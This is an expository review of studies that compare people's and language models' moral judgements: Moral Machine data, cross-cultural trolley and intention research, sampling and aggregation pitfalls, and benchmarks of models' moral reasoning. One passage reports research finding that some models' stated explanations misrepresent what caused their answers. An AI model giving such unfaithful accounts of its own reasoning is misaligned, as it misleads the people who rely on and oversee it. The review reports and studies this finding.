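The largest collection of moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the car will kill one of two groups of up to five characters. Visitors answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by choosing the outcome they prefer. The site varies nine features, including the characters' species, age, sex and number, whether they are crossing legally and whether the car has to swerve.

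The main measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), here the probability of sparing characters with a feature minus the probability of sparing characters without it. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the elderly. The effect of age was 0.49. Since one group survives in every dilemma, this means visitors spared the younger group roughly three times out of four. The same average could arise if nearly everyone leaned towards sparing the young, or if half of the visitors always spared them and the rest chose at random.

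Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster. Before clustering, the researchers rescaled all nine effects to vary equally between countries, so an effect that barely differed between countries counted as much as one that differed a lot.

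The worldwide figures pool everyone's decisions, which gives more weight to countries with more respondents. The number of respondents per country in the cluster analysis ranged from 101 to 448,125. A world average could instead weight countries equally or by population, and each choice gives a different baseline.

The same website offered a "Classic" mode with the switch, loop and footbridge cases. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the answers of 70,000 people who completed all three in random order, with at least 200 from each country. Asked what the man in the story should do, an average of 81% across countries chose to sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. In every country, support for the sacrifice was highest in the switch case and lowest in the footbridge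 case.

The share of people who accepted the sacrifice varied much more. Americans accepted it far more often than people in China or Japan, but the United States was among the most accepting Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least accepting Eastern ones. Using these countries to represent West and East would exaggerate the difference between the regions. Acceptance was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 for the three cases. Awad and colleagues suggest that endorsing the sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which is a greater disadvantage where friends are hard to replace. The correlation reached 0.95 for the switch case among Asian countries, but the reported significance level implies that only six countries were included.

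It is easier to establish that the order of cases is stable across populations than to explain why. Awad and colleagues attribute the stability to basic cognitive processes. A later study, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, objects that they offer no evidence for preferring this explanation to one based on cultural norms. Norms against pushing people to their deaths could presumably be just as widespread as a cognitive process.

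### Personal force in 45 countries

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested 27,502 people in 45 countries, repeating experiments by Greene and colleagues to separate personal force (the agent's use of their own muscles) from intention. Each person judged a trolley story and a similar story about a speedboat, rating from 1 to 9 how morally acceptable an action was.

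Personal force lowered the ratings in all three clusters of countries:

| | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of personal force, trolley | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Effect of personal force, speedboat | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

Bago and colleagues also tested whether personal force matters more when the harm is a means than when it is a side effect, as Greene and colleagues had found in the United States. They used a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't, and counted anything above 10 as strong evidence. For the trolley stories, the factor was about 150 billion in the Western cluster, 9.4 in the Southern one and 0.6 in the Eastern one.

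The evidence is too weak to conclude that the interaction occurs only in the Western cluster. The analysis covered 2,971 people in that cluster but only 690 in the Southern one and 323 in the Eastern one, and a Bayes factor of 0.6 is very weak evidence against an interaction. The results also depended on who was excluded. Bago and colleagues left 80.6% of the sample out of the main analysis, mostly because people already knew such dilemmas or failed a check on their attention or understanding. When they included people familiar with the dilemmas, the Bayes factor rose to about three million for the Southern cluster but only to 2.9 for the Eastern one.

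That exclusion rule complicates comparisons with language models. Over half of the full sample already knew moral dilemmas of this kind. Excluding these people gives a cleaner measure of untutored judgement, but they may be the fairer comparison for a model whose training text included discussions of the trolley problem.

Neither large survey covers societies with little internet access, and the few results from such places differ. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which indigenous people from the Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to accept sacrifices for the greater good. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among a horticultural population in Nicaragua. Adding a single "non-Western" group to a baseline would therefore not make it representative.

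### How much intention matters in ten societies

*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) provides the most direct evidence on whether people everywhere give intentions the same weight. The study drew on interviews with 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

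Each participant heard four stories covering four offences: hitting someone, poisoning a village well, stealing a bag and breaking a food taboo. In one story the agent acted intentionally, and in another by accident, for instance by picking up someone else's bag believing it was their own. The other two stories didn't mention intentions but gave the agent a motive either to commit the act or to avoid it. Participants used five-point scales to rate how bad the act was, how much punishment or reward the agent deserved and what others would think of the agent.

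Because intention and motive had similar effects, Barrett and colleagues combined them into a single contrast between high and low intent. They analysed the ratings with an ordered logit model, a regression for ordered answers that may not be evenly spaced. High intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating, though not its probability, by about 5. For example, if 50% of participants would call an accidental theft bad or very bad, about 83% would say the same of a high-intent theft, because the odds would rise from 1:1 to 5:1.

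The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and there was no significant overall effect among the Himba, who are herders in Namibia, or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. In the regression, the average effect is 1.62 on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation between societies of 0.51. The odds multiplier would therefore be about 3 in a society one standard deviation below the average and about 8.4 in a society one standard deviation above it. An effect of zero would be more than three standard deviations below the average. Each society's sample had only about 32 people, so the effect on Yasawa could be small rather than absent.

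The effect of intent also depended on the offence. Averaged across societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and 1.5 for the food taboo. The effect varied most between societies for theft and least for the food taboo, where it was small everywhere. For theft and poisoning, intent had a large effect in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa and little or none among the Himba, on Yasawa and among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania.

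A second set of stories tested excuses for hitting someone. People in nearly every society judged the agent much less harshly if he was defending himself or needed to get past someone to fetch a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and an honest mistake were strong excuses in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but made no difference on Yasawa. A sincere belief that it is praiseworthy to toughen up a weak person by hitting him was not an excuse in any society.

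Barrett and colleagues conclude that people in every society they studied take an agent's reasons into account in some way, but that the role of intentions varies between societies. A model that gives intention as much weight as people in Los Angeles do may therefore not match people elsewhere. However, the study compares judgements of the badness, punishment and reputational effects of intentional acts and accidents. It doesn't test whether people judge harm as a means to be less permissible than harm as a side effect, and judgements on that question could vary between societies more or less than judgements about accidents do.

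### Do the answers mean the same thing?

Societies that rate offences differently may not differ in their moral judgements. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, a 2016 post on the Cognition and Culture site, Dan Sperber doubts that notions such as "bad person" and "on purpose" are similar enough across the ten societies to compare their ratings. The Yasawans gave nearly the same mild rating to every offence. He suggests they may have thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft they rated also takes place among strangers, whereas almost everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else.

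Clark Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might account for some, much or all of the variation. This is a large concession, because the study's main conclusion is about moral judgement, not how people read stories. But the results include some evidence against Sperber's explanation of the Yasawans' answers. The Yasawans rated hitting someone less harshly when the agent acted in self-defence or out of necessity, so they did not simply point to the middle of the scale for every story. Their indifference to whether harm was accidental still needs another explanation. Barrett and colleagues mention that some Pacific societies discourage speculation about other people's reasons.

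People may also understand intentions and still set them aside for some purposes. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet the same people consider intention when they reason about other wrongs, and even about blame for incest. Someone who asked only what must be done after incest would wrongly conclude that the Malagasy ignore intentions.

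A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, also ask whether a concept such as values or personality means the same thing when researchers apply it to a language model. If it is hard to establish that a "3" from Yasawa and a "3" from Los Angeles express the same judgement, it is presumably no easier to do so for a "3" from a chatbot. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by comparing how each group's ratings change between versions of a story, because a general habit of giving high or low ratings cancels out. This doesn't help if the groups understand the change to the story differently.

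### Who is missing from an online sample

Visitors to the Moral Machine were self-selected, and many probably came because a friend had shared a result. About 20,000 of the people who answered the classic trolley cases filled in an optional survey about themselves. Of these, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. They were more left-wing and less religious than the general population. People who chose to fill in the survey may differ from other visitors, so the composition of the full sample is uncertain.

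The choice of sample can matter as much as the difference between two moral cases. In the 42-country survey, 51% of respondents chose the shove on the footbridge, but only 17% of those in *Many Labs 2* called it permissible. The wording is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 42-country survey asked what someone "should" do, which is, if anything, a stricter standard than permissibility. Awad and colleagues point to earlier evidence that acceptance has risen to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990, and add that other characteristics of their sample may have contributed. A model that approved of the shove in 17% of its answers would match one multinational baseline, *Many Labs 2*, but fall 34 percentage points below the other.

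Researchers can correct some of this imbalance by reweighting. If *h*₉ is the share of "yes" answers in group *g* and *w*₉ is that group's share of the real population, the corrected figure is

Σ₉ *w*₉*h*₉.

If 58% of men and 40% of women approve of a sacrifice, a sample that is 75% men will show 53.5% approval, while a population with equal numbers of men and women would show 49%. Researchers can reweight the sample to match the population, but only on characteristics they measured. Reweighting also assumes that the women who took part resemble those who didn't, and it can't recover the views of people who would never visit a website to answer questions about whom a car should kill.

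### When the average describes nobody

Even a perfectly representative sample would not settle what to do when groups disagree. If 51% of people approve of the shove, the average looks neutral, but a neutral answer matches neither the people who approve nor the people who disapprove.

The average effect of a feature can be equally misleading. Suppose that people in one population rate harm as a means one point below harm as a side effect, while people in another rate them the same. A sample with 80% of its members from the first population has an average effect of 0.8 points, and a sample with 20% has an effect of 0.2. Both averages depend on the mix of participants, and neither is the effect in either population. A model with an effect of 0.8 would still appear to match human judgements if it were compared with the first sample.

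Majority answers can also combine into a set of views that no one holds. Here three groups of equal size judge three stories:

| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Group B | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Group C | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Majority | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

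Each group finds a different one of the three acts impermissible, but all three are permissible under the majority baseline. A model that approved of everything would score 100%, and a model that answered exactly like group A would score 67%. If the groups are following different principles, a model trained on the majority answers would learn none of those principles.

### Models against the world average

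In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), 52 models released up to the end of 2024 chose between the two outcomes of Moral Machine dilemmas. Most of the older models answered 50,000 dilemmas and most of the newer ones 10,000. The researchers calculated each model's nine AMCEs and measured how far they lay from the worldwide human ones:

distance = √[Σₐ(*m*ₐ − *h*ₐ)²],

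where *m*ₐ and *h*ₐ are the effects of feature *a* in the model and in people. A version of GPT-4 from January 2024 came closest, at 0.6. The three Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored 0.7 to 0.8, the main GPT-4o models 0.9 to 1.0, Claude 3 Opus 1.2 and two small Gemma 2 models 2.0. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer to people (a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance), but newer versions were often no closer than the ones they replaced.

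A program that chose by coin toss provides a reference point for these distances. All nine of its effects would be zero, and its distance from the human profile would be about 1.1 or 1.2, based on the rounded human values that bin Ahmad and Takemoto give. Claude 3 Opus was therefore no closer to the human profile than this program. The median distance for the open models was 1.2, so about half of them were no closer either.

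A distance also does not show the direction of the differences. The next table gives approximate effects for four of the nine features. The last column describes a group of three models with similar preferences, including Claude 3 Opus.

| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
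| Fit over less fit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

GPT-4 mostly exaggerated human preferences, while the Claude models clearly reversed two of the four. Many people would welcome some of these departures, such as not favouring the physically fit. The models' answers also varied little, as the first row shows. An effect of 0.6 means sparing the humans about 80% of the time, and an effect of 0.9 means 95%, so the minority view among people is almost absent from the models' answers.

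All of these distances are from a single world average, which pools countries that differ. Each country's distance from that average would be a useful comparison. If some countries were 0.6 away, GPT-4 would be no more unusual than they are. A model might also be far from the average because it closely matches one of the clusters.

Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 models on Moral Machine dilemmas in more than a hundred languages and found that the models' agreement with people varied considerably between languages. But a language is a poor substitute for a population. People speak French in both France, which belongs to the Southern cluster, and Canada, which belongs to the Western one, so a prompt in French doesn't specify which population's judgements the model should match. If a model answers differently in French and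 English, the cause could be cultural knowledge, a small shift in meaning in translation or weaker training in one of the languages.

Evaluations can also test whether models match the spread of human opinion. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo et al., 2025) compared the distributions of people's and models' judgements on everyday dilemmas. Models matched people well only where people largely agreed, and their explanations drew on a narrower set of values than people's did.

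### Verdicts from a forum

Online forums provide millions of human verdicts at almost no cost. On "Am I the Asshole", the source of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's posts, commenters give the verdicts and readers vote on the comments. The disputes are attractive as a baseline because they are real and far more varied than trolley problems, but the people judging them are another self-selected sample.

Selection affects the forum's verdicts at several stages. People choose which conflicts to post and tell only their own side. Readers mainly see posts that have attracted attention, and only some readers comment. The forum then labels each post with the verdict in the most popular comment, so a post can get the same label whether 55% or 95% of voters hold that view. Users also judge who is at fault in a dispute, which is closer to judging blame than permissibility.

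Commenters can read one another, unlike participants in an experiment. If any two commenters' deviations from the general public's view have a correlation of *r*, then *k* comments are worth only

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. With 200 comments and a correlation of 0.1, that is fewer than ten. The correlation could come from an early comment that others copy or from attitudes that the forum's regulars share. More comments would not solve the problem, because at this correlation even a million are worth no more than ten.

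Verdicts from a forum are a good baseline for predicting how its users will judge a post. To use them as a baseline for people in general, a researcher would have to show a sample of the posts to a more representative group and check how often the verdicts agree. If a model's verdicts match the forum's, the researcher would also have to check whether the model had memorised the posts and replies.

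### Three ways to keep the disagreement

The most obvious way to avoid a misleading average is to set a separate baseline for each group. This could show, for example, that a model's judgements resemble those of young American men but differ from those of older women in Japan. Separate baselines are expensive because each group needs its own sample. The standard error of a percentage near 50% is about 9 points with 32 people per group, roughly the number Barrett and colleagues had in each society, and about 3.5 points with 200, the minimum in the 42-country survey.

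Differences between countries also account for little of the disagreement. Suppose 51% of people approve of the shove on average, and the figure varies between countries with a standard deviation of 10 points. The total variance of the yes/no answers is 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.25, and differences between countries contribute 0.10², or 0.01. So 96% of the variance is between people in the same country. Separate baselines are most useful when there is reason to expect a particular group to differ.

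Matching the whole distribution of answers preserves disagreement within a group, but pooling several groups can hide the differences between them. If 90% of one group and 10% of an equally large group say "yes", a model that outputs "yes" half the time matches the pooled distribution exactly but is 40 points away from each group. Each group's distribution is a better target where the sample is large enough.

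A model built to predict survey results should match the distribution of people's answers, but it is less clear that a chatbot giving advice should. If people are evenly split on a dilemma, a chatbot that matches them will give about half its users the verdict that an act is permissible and the rest the opposite verdict. Most users would be helped more by an answer that explains why people disagree, but a test that scores single verdicts would give that answer no credit.

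The easiest remedy is to report how much people disagreed about each item and to score agreed and contested items separately. For example, a test might have 60 items on which at least 90% of people agree and 40 on which they are nearly evenly split. One model gives the majority answer on 57 of the agreed items and 20 of the contested ones, and another gives it on 45 and 32. Both score 77%, but the first differs from the majority mainly on items that divide people, while the second gives the minority answer on 15 items where people nearly all agree. Researchers can make this comparison with any dataset that keeps the individual ratings, as long as it has enough raters per item to tell a real split from chance.

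## Studies that compare reasons, and studies that use experts or blind raters

People who agree that an act was wrong may disagree about why. One person may condemn a broken promise because somebody got hurt, and another because it was a promise. Researchers who compare only verdicts can't see this difference, and they can't detect a model that reaches the same verdict for neither reason. Some researchers have therefore compared the reasons that people and models give. Others have asked experts to write down what a good answer should contain, or have asked readers to choose between answers without telling them that a model wrote some of them.

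### The same verdict for different reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts and reasons for 500 short items from ETHICS, a set of moral test questions published in 2021. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, and so did seven models. The models were a frontier group of three (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four smaller open models.

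Respondents gave their reasons in a different form for each kind of item. In the "commonsense" items, they said whether an act was morally wrong and, if so, chose one or more of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. In the "deontology" items, one person reminds another of a duty, and the other gives an excuse. Respondents judged whether the excuse was reasonable and then classified it, for example as irrelevant or morally wrong. In the "justice" items, they judged whether a person's expectation was reasonable and whether that person deserved what they expected.

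The frontier models matched the majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88.1%. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the majority verdict of three people varies less than the verdict of one. If annotators judge independently, a fourth would match the majority of the other three between 88% of the time (if all the disagreement comes from items on which people are evenly split) and 93% (if it is spread evenly over the items). The frontier models therefore did about as well as another annotator would have, or slightly worse.

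To compare choices of principles, Machidon and colleagues used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles that both respondents chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

If a person chooses harm and promise-keeping and a model chooses harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. For questions that allow only one reason, the table gives the share of pairs that chose the same reason.

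| | Among people | Among frontier models | Between people and all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, principles | .420 | .687 | .350 |
| Deontology, principles | .265 | .478 | .235 |
| Deontology, type of excuse | .632 | .767 | .537 |
| Justice, reason | .727 | .760 | .648 |

People overlapped with one another by only .42, so most of the gap between .35 and 1 reflects disagreement among people. The last column also includes the weaker open models. Jaccard overlap also falls when one side lists more principles. If a person names only harm and a model names harm, respect and justice, the overlap is again 0.33, although the model gave the person's reason. The figures in the middle column are the most distinctive, because the frontier models agreed with one another on reasons much more than people did.

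The deontology items provide better evidence that the reasons differ. People most often classified an excuse as irrelevant (37.9% of choices), while the frontier models most often classified it as morally wrong (57.0%). In one item, a driver is asked whether he's supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he answers that he doesn't have to because he stole the car. The annotators and models all rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant, since thieves owe the toll too. Every model marked it as morally wrong, which is true of the theft but doesn't explain why the toll is still due.

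Perhaps the models only understood the label differently. Someone could reasonably call that excuse "morally wrong" because it appeals to a crime. That explanation fits less well when a man says he needn't walk the dog today because he walked it yesterday, an excuse several models also called morally wrong. But the five annotators, who had a broadly Central European background, could also share a particular way of using the labels, so the comparison is worth repeating with a larger group.

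Models that matched people's verdicts did not always match their reasons. Claude and Gemini agreed with the majority almost equally often, but Gemini's distribution of reasons was considerably further from people's than Claude's was.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

Machidon and colleagues treat the models' reasons as statements to compare with people's, not as evidence of what caused the verdicts. Reasons that a model writes after its verdict can't have influenced it. If the model writes the reasons first, they may influence the verdict, but it might reach the same verdict whatever it writes. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models' explanations left out or misrepresented what had caused their answers, including in models that reason at length before answering.

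People can't always explain their moral judgements either. Cushman, Young and Hauser's participants, for instance, usually couldn't explain why they had rated harm used as a means differently from harm caused as a side effect. A study that compares people's stated reasons with a model's may therefore be comparing two sets of inaccurate explanations.

Kasat and colleagues tried to check whether models' reasons matched their choices. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, collected over 600 answers, and had other models sort the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. These stages run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of the answers fell into the top two stages, compared with typically about 20% of adults' reasoning. Some models also gave high-stage reasons for actions that the study associates with lower stages. The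 researchers call this mismatch "moral decoupling" and suspect that training teaches models the vocabulary of mature moral reasoning without the substance.

The first result shows that models favour a certain vocabulary, which fits the researchers' suspicion. The evidence that models' reasons are decoupled from their actions is weaker, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than actions. In his best-known dilemma, a man can steal a drug to save his dying wife, and reasons at any stage can support either stealing it or refusing to. A mismatch between the stage of a reason and the stage of an action therefore depends on how the researchers assigned stages to actions.

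A more direct test is to change the facts that a model cites. If the model says that an act was wrong because it broke a promise, a researcher can remove the promise from the story and ask again. A changed verdict is evidence that the promise mattered, but an unchanged one is harder to interpret, because the act may have been wrong for two reasons, each sufficient alone. Experiments that vary one detail at a time already show whether the verdict changes, and researchers could also ask for the reasons behind it.

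### Finding what matters in a story

Most vignettes simplify the moral problem for the reader. They leave out irrelevant details such as the weather, use words such as "steal" and "lie", and end with a choice between two actions. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that such stories can't test whether a model notices what is morally relevant. In the invented case of the flood, a standard vignette states that Ines knows a man is asleep in the cellar. A harder version might give the water levels, the age of the sluices and the street names, and mention in passing that the cellar's tenant works nights.

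Kilov and colleagues divide moral skill into five components:

1. identifying the morally relevant features of a situation;
2. weighing how important each one is;
3. explaining why each one matters;
4. combining these reasons into an overall judgement;
5. recognising what further information would help.

They had six models and a group of lay people answer questions about all five for twelve published stories. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each component. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning such contests into scores, gives each source of answers a score *β* so that

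Pr(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*β*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ))).

The lay answers have a score of zero. GPT-4o's score for identifying relevant features was 0.33, which means its answer would beat the lay answer 58% of the time. In this experiment, no model did significantly worse than the lay answers on any component.

For a second experiment, the researchers took stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o rewrite them to remove morally loaded words and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers. The table shows how often each model's answer would beat the lay answer on identifying relevant features, calculated from the reported scores. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

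| | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than lay people at weighing the features. None of the models differed significantly from lay people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching an overall judgement. Gemini did better at recognising missing information.

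The change between experiments fits the explanation that models have trouble picking out what matters from many details. But the two experiments also used different stories, assessors and lay answers. The difference in lay answers matters most, because each story had only one, which the researchers had chosen as the best of about five. If the twelve answers they chose for the second experiment were better than those in the first, every model's score would have fallen. To separate these explanations, researchers could write two versions of each story, one that highlights the relevant facts and one that buries them, and collect lay answers to both in the same way.

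The selection also means that each model's first answer was compared with a selected human answer, not a typical one, so matching the lay score is more impressive than it sounds.

The philosophers did no better than lay people on any component, even though the researchers had picked the best of three philosophers' answers for each story. Expertise in moral philosophy may not help with everyday dilemmas, just as it doesn't protect philosophers from order effects. Another possible explanation is that the assessors, who were ordinary people recruited online, couldn't recognise the better answer. Their choices were only moderately consistent. On average, about 73% of assessors sided with the majority, but with about 8 to 12 assessors per comparison, random choices would produce majorities of 61% to 64%.

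Kilov and colleagues published the final version of the study in July 2026, but all six models are now old, so the experiments are more useful for their method than as a description of current systems.

### Scoring answers against experts' criteria

Experts can also judge a model's answer without comparing it to anyone else's. *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, contains 1,000 dilemmas in which a model either advises a person or must act itself. For each dilemma, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria for a good analysis, and a second expert reviewed them. The 53 experts, nearly two thirds of whom had a doctorate, produced 23,018 criteria. Most concern the reasoning, and comparatively few concern the final advice. For example, a criterion may check whether the reasoning identifies a certain consideration or explains how two considerations bear on each other.

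Each criterion has a weight from +3 for something critically important to −3 for a serious fault. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. Ignoring the signs of the weights, the score is

100 × (weight of good points made + weight of faults avoided) / total weight.

Suppose an answer about Ines's case is scored on whether it weighs five lives against one (+3), mentions that she knows about the man (+2), considers what she owes his family (+1) and advises her to hide what she did (−3). An answer that does only the first two scores 100 × (3 + 2 + 3)/9, or 89. A blank answer scores 33 here because it also gets the 3 points for avoiding the fault. In the real benchmark, faults carry only about a tenth of the total weight, so a blank answer would score about 10.

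This design avoids treating one verdict as correct. To check that it works, the researchers had six experts write poor, middling and good analyses of 30 dilemmas, and the scores distinguished the three levels. Five other experts wrote good analyses that reached the opposite conclusions, and these scored about the same as the first set (0.55 and 0.53). The automated judge is probably the weakest part. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken matches, was only about 76% in the group of answers where it did worst. Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so the researchers report a second score that corrects for length.

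### Asking models to write the criteria

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) question the pessimistic conclusions of several earlier papers and argue that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. (Lazar also worked on the study with Kilov.) They argue this because the experts had to list everything a good analysis might include, whereas the models had to write an analysis, and a sensible one doesn't mention every possible consideration. They therefore gave models the experts' task. For 100 of the dilemmas, each model wrote its own criteria, and the automated judge checked whether each of the expert's points appeared among them.

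| | Score of the model's open answer | Expert points covered by the model's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

They conclude that even small models can identify most of the considerations experts identify, and that the low scores for open answers come from the task. The figures are a reason not to read a score of 70 as evidence that a model is unaware of the other 30% of the considerations.

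But a test of moral reasoning should separate strong models from weak ones, and this one hardly does. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more of the experts' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. On the open answers, the same two models scored 18 points apart. Either small, old models can identify nearly everything relevant to these dilemmas, or the judge finds matches too easily. It compares each expert point with a whole list of criteria and checks whether any of them makes the same underlying point. A few general criteria, such as one about the effects on everyone involved, could match a large share of the experts' points.

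Zhu and Lazar report no control for this, but one would be easy to run. The judge could look for the experts' points about one dilemma among a model's criteria for an unrelated one. If it still found 60% of them, the best and worst models in the table would have covered about 73% and 53% of the points that generic criteria can't match, a considerable difference. If it found only 10%, the corrected figures would be 88% and 79%, and Zhu and Lazar's reading would look much stronger.

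A stricter comparison in the same paper finds less overlap between the experts' points and the models' criteria. It measures similarity with an embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. At the similarity threshold used in the paper, 46.5% of the experts' points had no counterpart among the models' criteria. This probably understates the overlap because, as Zhu and Lazar point out, two criteria can express the same concern in different words. The true figure presumably lies between the results of the two comparisons, but that is a wide range.

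They also find that the models' criteria include points the experts missed. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, two methods both identified 5,748 points that only the models had and 2,542 that only the experts had. Nearly half of the models' extra points concern what Zhu and Lazar call practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting practical steps. These points are good advice for answering almost any dilemma. On consequences, harms and benefits, which depend more on the particular case, the experts had slightly more unique points than the models (917 versus 878).

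Zhu and Lazar's last argument is that the experts worded many criteria too narrowly. The instructions asked for points that most good answers would include. But for a dilemma about a student who wants to keep a German shepherd at college, an expert's criterion required an *honest* assessment of whether a small dormitory room was both suitable and humane. It seems harsh that GPT-5.4's answer failed this criterion, since it met a model-written one about whether the accommodation suited the dog. When Zhu and Lazar had models rewrite the 44% of criteria that GPT-5.4 judged too narrow, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

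Scores were bound to rise somewhat, since the rewriting was meant to make the criteria more general. One original criterion was that refusing medication would leave the patient's therapist without a clear way forward, and its replacement covers the practical implications of refusing in general. Almost any competent answer will meet the new criterion, but the original may have been the point that only a thoughtful adviser would raise. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Their scores had been almost as close before (69.7 and 70.2), so the original benchmark also does a poor job of distinguishing recent models.

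A score of 70 is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people do. Zhu and Lazar point out that the benchmark has no human comparison for the task of writing an analysis, but the experts' essays on 30 dilemmas come close to one. The scale of their scores is unclear, because the paper's formula, as printed, runs from −1 to 1, while its text describes a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 0.53 for the good essays could therefore mean about 77 out of 100, slightly above the best of the 13 models, or 53, well below all of them. Scoring essays by experts and models on the same dilemmas, with the same length limit, would show how they compare.

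### Blind comparisons

In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's. Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version, and a comparative one in which the judge decides whose answers are morally better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran both with GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). Their 286 American participants read ten pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 wrote one explanation and an undergraduate on an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers had picked the best of the undergraduates' answers.

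Participants first rated the explanations without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's as better on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed. They then learned that a computer had written one of each pair, and they identified it at a rate better than chance. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers because the answers seemed too good.

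One pair concerned a man who holds a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student wrote that he had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction, although the story doesn't say that he got any money or that the victim was hard-working. GPT-4 wrote about the victim's right to safety and autonomy. Its answer is both more careful and more polished, so the comparison can't show which quality explains the preference for it. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the preference to style.

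*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o with a philosopher, a more demanding comparison than students. The philosopher, Kwame Anthony Appiah, writes "The Ethicist", an advice column in the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice that Appiah and GPT-4o gave on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, but their ratings of nuance did not differ significantly. In an earlier part of the study, GPT's explanations also scored slightly higher than those of ordinary people.

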